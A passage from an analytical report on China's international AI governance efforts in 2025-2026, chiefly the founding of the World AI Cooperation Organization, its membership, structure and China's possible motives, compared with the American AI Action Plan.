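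In 2025, Li's three subjects were wider access to existing AI, joint innovation and joint governance. He described AI as a global public good, offered to share Chinese technology and experience with the Global South, and promised more open-source work. He warned that without global consensus, AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). The main change was that the vague international mechanism of 2024 had become a named organization, WAICO. The Action Plan released the same day does not mention WAICO.

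Li was clearer than the Action Plan about human control. He argued that people should harness and control AI however it develops. He named more familiar risks, including AI systems that make things up, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, according to China Daily (2025). Concordia AI, whose staff were in the room, found that the official summary added little to China's known positions on safety. Li's full remarks went into more depth, but the government did not publish them.

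### The American plan of the same week

On 23 July 2025, three days before the Chinese plan appeared, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. Despite the similar titles, the American plan recommends actions for US federal agencies, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to the whole world. A fairer comparison for the American plan's domestic parts is China's "AI Plus" policy, a programme for spreading AI through the Chinese economy.

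The American and Chinese plans both encourage developers to release open models, which others can download and adapt. The White House argues that such models could become global standards and should reflect American values, whereas China presents open source as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to obtain. Each government would benefit if the rest of the world built on its own companies' models. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes China's policy as "openness to the diffusion of Chinese capabilities", in contrast to open markets or a free flow of information. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (India's World, 2026), which quotes him, concludes that both countries are trying to spread their technology while protecting their advantages.

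The Chinese and White House plans differ sharply on international bodies. The Chinese plan makes the UN the main channel and supports the ITU's role in standards. The White House lists both among the bodies that have worked on AI governance, but complains that too many such efforts have favoured burdensome rules or come under the influence of Chinese companies. It wants to counter that influence and would prefer that the United States and its allies set the standards.

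The American plan proposes selling allies complete packages of chips, models and software, and more strictly enforcing the controls that keep advanced chips from China. The Chinese plan has no section on exports, but it calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", of which the chip controls are the obvious example.

China may not follow its own advice on this. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models (cited in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). But leaders of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Such controls would be hard to reconcile with the 2025 plan unless China classed its best models as sensitive.

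### The action plans of 2026

Chinese ministries put their names to two more plans at WAIC on 17 July 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development together with other departments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guided the drafting of the other plan, which covers AI ethics. This partly answers Concordia AI's objection that nobody seemed to be responsible for the 2025 plan.

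The cooperation plan has eight initiatives, on data, computing power, open source, industrial applications, talent, standards, safety governance and "AI for Good", according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). Nearly all of these come from the 2025 plan. The part on safety, as summarized in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), advocates open platforms for sharing best practices in almost the same words as point 10. The plan does not name WAICO, which 29 countries had founded the day before, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

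The ethics plan keeps the idea of risk tiers and again leaves each country to act according to its own conditions. It does, however, direct the industry ministry to help carry out the plan with international organizations and to promote the teaching of technology ethics in China's schools and universities, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). A third document covered a newer subject, how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can trust and work with one another.

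The more striking change on safety was Xi Jinping's explicit reference to "loss of control" in his speech at the conference. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically. Triolo recounts a leading AI safety researcher joking that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". DigiChina cautions that it is unclear whether Xi meant the same thing by "loss of control" as safety researchers do.

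Graylin and colleagues' conversations in Shanghai support that caution. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice mostly meant security and control of information, and he found that the laboratories largely did not treat loss of control as a priority. He expects proposals on loss of control to make little progress with Chinese authorities, and thinks cooperation against the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons is more likely to succeed. Several people he met also supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a standard would give countries a common basis for recognizing one another's tests, as the 2025 Action Plan had proposed.

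## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to treaty

WAICO went from Premier Li Qiang's proposal to a signed founding agreement in just under a year, which is fast for an international organization.

### The proposal of July 2025

China Daily reported that Li presented the new body on 26 July 2025 as part of China's efforts to make AI development and governance more open, inclusive and equitable. According to unnamed sources in Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), China was tentatively considering Shanghai for the headquarters and described the proposal as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

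Chinese accounts differed on what the organization would do first. China Daily's *世界人工智能合作组织 global AI cooperation organization* (2025) puts cooperation on innovation first in its list of goals and describes WAICO as a platform for matching supply and demand, which presumably means connecting countries that need AI systems with those that can provide them. But Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Foreign Ministry official, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Such guidelines could shape how governments regulate AI, whereas a matching platform is mostly a trade service.

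Ma also said any willing government could join. China had not published a charter, so it was unclear who would pay for the organization, how members would make decisions and whether those decisions would be binding.

### The American refusal and Xi's renewed call

On 24 September 2025, the United States ruled out joining any such organization. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". His objection applied to the UN's own plans as well as China's.

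Xi Jinping took up the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. The United States is an APEC member, but President Donald Trump had left South Korea before the leaders' meeting began. By June 2026 China was "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

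In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Slovakia, CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová makes a careful version of the argument that China filled a gap left by the United States. She describes American policy as confusing and quick to change, citing short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. A government that wants dependable access to AI might therefore see China as the steadier partner.

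This could explain why some countries signed, but not why China made the proposal. Li announced WAICO two months before Kratsios spoke, and China had raised the idea of an international AI institution in 2023, when the United States was still active in AI diplomacy. The gap was also smaller than the argument suggests, since the UN went ahead with its scientific panel and global dialogue, and the United States endorsed the non-binding New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

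### From 29 signatures to China's ratification

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, while Russia sent an official from the president's office.

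Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted to ratify the agreement, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee's one-sentence decision attaches no conditions. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, but he did not name the 38th.

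Chinese officials use "founding member" loosely, applying it to every country that has signed, although there is no public record of a second ratification. Guo also spoke of advancing preparations for the organization and getting it into operation, which suggests that WAICO was not yet a working body in November 2026 and that the agreement had probably not entered into force.

### What the agreement sets up

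The Foreign Ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation on AI and AI governance, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its seat is in Shanghai.

The most detailed public summary comes from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the agreement provides for these elements:

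- Council: it makes the decisions, and can create subsidiary bodies and working groups.
- Secretariat: it carries out the Council's decisions.
- Observers: the Council can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organization as an observer.
- Membership: any state can join.

SESEC does not mention a formal role for companies, researchers or civil society, although the Council could invite outsiders into a working group. The omission fits the preference for governance by states that China had already expressed in its 2025 Action Plan.

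SESEC lists three priorities. The first is building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching supply and demand, including through joint work on open-source AI. The third is supporting the UN, particularly in carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

The guidelines that Ma had wanted to draft first are not among the three. But the RCC, a communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, puts harmonizing standards first among WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It also lists interoperability, the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together.

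Neither the Foreign Ministry nor SESEC describes the rules on voting, money, withdrawal or entry into force. Treaties that create organizations usually have such rules, so the agreement may well contain them. They matter a great deal for China's influence:

- Voting: under majority voting, the other members could outvote China. If the Council needs consensus, China can block anything, but so can Lesotho.
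- Money: if China pays most of the budget, the Secretariat will depend on it whatever the voting rules are.
- Withdrawal: a member that can leave quickly and cheaply risks less by joining.
- Entry into force: the more ratifications the agreement requires, the longer WAICO will have to wait before it can legally begin work.

WAICO's published functions do not give it the power to inspect AI systems or punish members. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes a much stronger organization in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), published eight days after the signing. It would set binding safety standards for high-risk uses of AI and check that members comply. It would also have a technology transfer fund, a shared pool of computing power and an advisory council in which affected communities and AI developers have the same weight as governments.

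Huang does not expect states to accept all of this at once. He suggests a general treaty first, followed by separate protocols as members agree on more. WAICO could develop this way, but its members would first have to want a stronger organization. Many of them signed up to a body that promises training and technology, and they might be less keen on one that inspects them.

### Outside the UN, with the Secretary-General present

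WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). The General Assembly therefore cannot give it instructions or approve its budget, and UN member states do not automatically belong to it. This is a change from 2023, when China's Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions on a new institution within the UN framework.

China probably gained speed and control by working outside the UN. It could write a draft, invite the countries that liked it and hold the ceremony in Shanghai. At the UN it would have had to negotiate with the United States, which had already refused. But WAICO can represent only the countries that join it.

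Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

Guterres's presence gave the new organization some legitimacy, but it did not make WAICO part of the UN. His remarks set a standard that WAICO is far from meeting, since its 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's membership. He still had good reason to be friendly, because WAICO's members promise to support UN agreements on AI and the United States had just rejected the UN's role in governing AI.

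### Who joined and who did not

SESEC's list of the first 37 signatories, which counts Russia as part of Asia, looks like this:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
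| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 country or European Union member is on the list. India, which hosted the New Delhi summit, is missing too, as are South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico. Saudi Arabia and Singapore are also absent, although they were among the countries on whose behalf China presented its UN resolution in 2024.

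WAICO has much narrower support than that resolution, which had 143 co-sponsors. Many governments also had officials nearby when the agreement opened for signature. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that officials from 102 countries and international organizations came to the 2026 conference. Some governments may need more time, because a treaty requires more preparation at home than a resolution does.

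SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. National population figures add up to about 40 percent of the world total, somewhat less than the estimate, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the group's population.

The membership extends beyond China's closest partners. Cuba, Belarus and Russia were predictable members, but Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are large democracies that also work with Western governments on AI. Most members have limited AI capability of their own, as SESEC points out. Few could offer the others much advanced technology, so China is likely to be the main supplier.

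### What Indonesia gains and takes on

Indonesia shows why a country might join without choosing China over the West. It already took part in other AI forums as a G20 member and a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, and it has been negotiating to join the OECD since 2024. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed for Indonesia in Shanghai, which suggests that the government cared about trade and investment at least as much as rules.

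Suppose Indonesia's health ministry wants software that helps rural clinics read chest X-rays. If WAICO works as described, the ministry could state its needs through the matching platform and receive an offer from a Chinese company, perhaps based on an open model that Indonesian engineers can adapt. Indonesian officials could train in China, and a WAICO working group might supply a standard for testing the software. Indonesia would presumably also have a say in the Council over what the organization does next.

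Some of these benefits do not depend on joining. Indonesia could buy the same software directly, and Xi offered his 5,000 training places to developing countries in general. Even if China reserved every place for the other 37 founding members, an equal share would be only about 135 places over five years, which is very few for a country of more than 280 million people.

The costs are harder to estimate. Indonesia would have to ratify the agreement and might have to pay a yearly contribution. The larger cost could come later if its clinics and regulators build their systems around standards that suit Chinese products, because switching suppliers would then be expensive. Indonesia can limit this risk by using several suppliers and insisting on international standards, which is easier for a large economy than for Lesotho or Togo.

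### What China wants from it

Chinese officials present WAICO as a public good for countries that had little part in writing the rules. Xinhua quotes Xi as calling it an answer to "the call of the Global South". Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in November 2026 that AI governance was fragmented, lagged behind the technology and badly under-represented developing countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

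There is a good case for this view, since the UN's advisory panel had found 118 countries outside all seven of the initiatives it examined, and WAICO is open to any of them. A poor country may reasonably prefer an imperfect organization it can join to a better one that excludes it. But several prominent members, including Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, were not among those 118 countries, most of which have not signed.

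Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, sees WAICO as a means of spreading state-centred norms. In his contribution to the CEIAS collection, he argues that institutions gain influence by bringing governments together, training officials and setting technical standards, which gradually changes what counts as good practice. WAICO could do this without replacing any existing forum, because its members could take China's approach into the more influential ones.

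Caster worries most about the norm of "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet and digital technology within its borders. He believes in practice it means accepting state control of information and weakening human rights law. He also thinks China supports the UN selectively, favouring the Global Digital Compact, in which states have more control, over the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting with a larger role for companies and civil society.

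SESEC reports that the agreement upholds respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", which gives Caster's argument some support. But his argument depends on members adopting Chinese practices after seeing them, and there is no evidence of that yet. Brazil and South Africa have their own courts, privacy laws and civil society groups, which would make those practices harder to adopt. Caster himself calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

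Blablová doubts that setting norms is the right place to start. She describes WAICO as mostly a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. The programmes Xi announced at the conference support this description, since China could have provided the training, cooperation centres and weather-warning system without a treaty. She adds that norms may spread more through infrastructure and AI models than through documents, so a container could still have the effect that Caster fears.

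China may also have a commercial motive. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in the same collection that China wants open models to become the world's default. An organization that matches buyers with suppliers would help. She doubts that Chinese companies will earn much from open models, because nobody can charge a high price for long for a model that anyone can use.

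Blablová also suggests that WAICO could give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". Its members could agree on a position in Shanghai and present it in New York or Geneva as the view of 38 countries. This would be valuable even if WAICO never ran a successful project, and it would explain why China so strongly emphasized the number of founding members. However, the members disagree about a lot, and Brazil or Indonesia would not automatically follow China's lead.

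These explanations can all be partly true, but Blablová's container fits the evidence best for now. The known projects are ones China could run alone, and WAICO has not published a standard or a joint position. Its first years of work should make the picture clearer:

- A public good: members other than China get their own proposals through the Council, and companies from other countries can offer their products on the matching platform.
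- A means of spreading norms: members copy WAICO guidelines into their laws, or promote them together in bodies such as the ITU.
- A container: the first projects turn out to be ones that China had already promised, with Chinese ministries still paying for them and running them.
- A caucus: members submit joint texts at the UN, especially on subjects where they used to disagree.

Joint texts will probably be more revealing than voting records, because the General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote.
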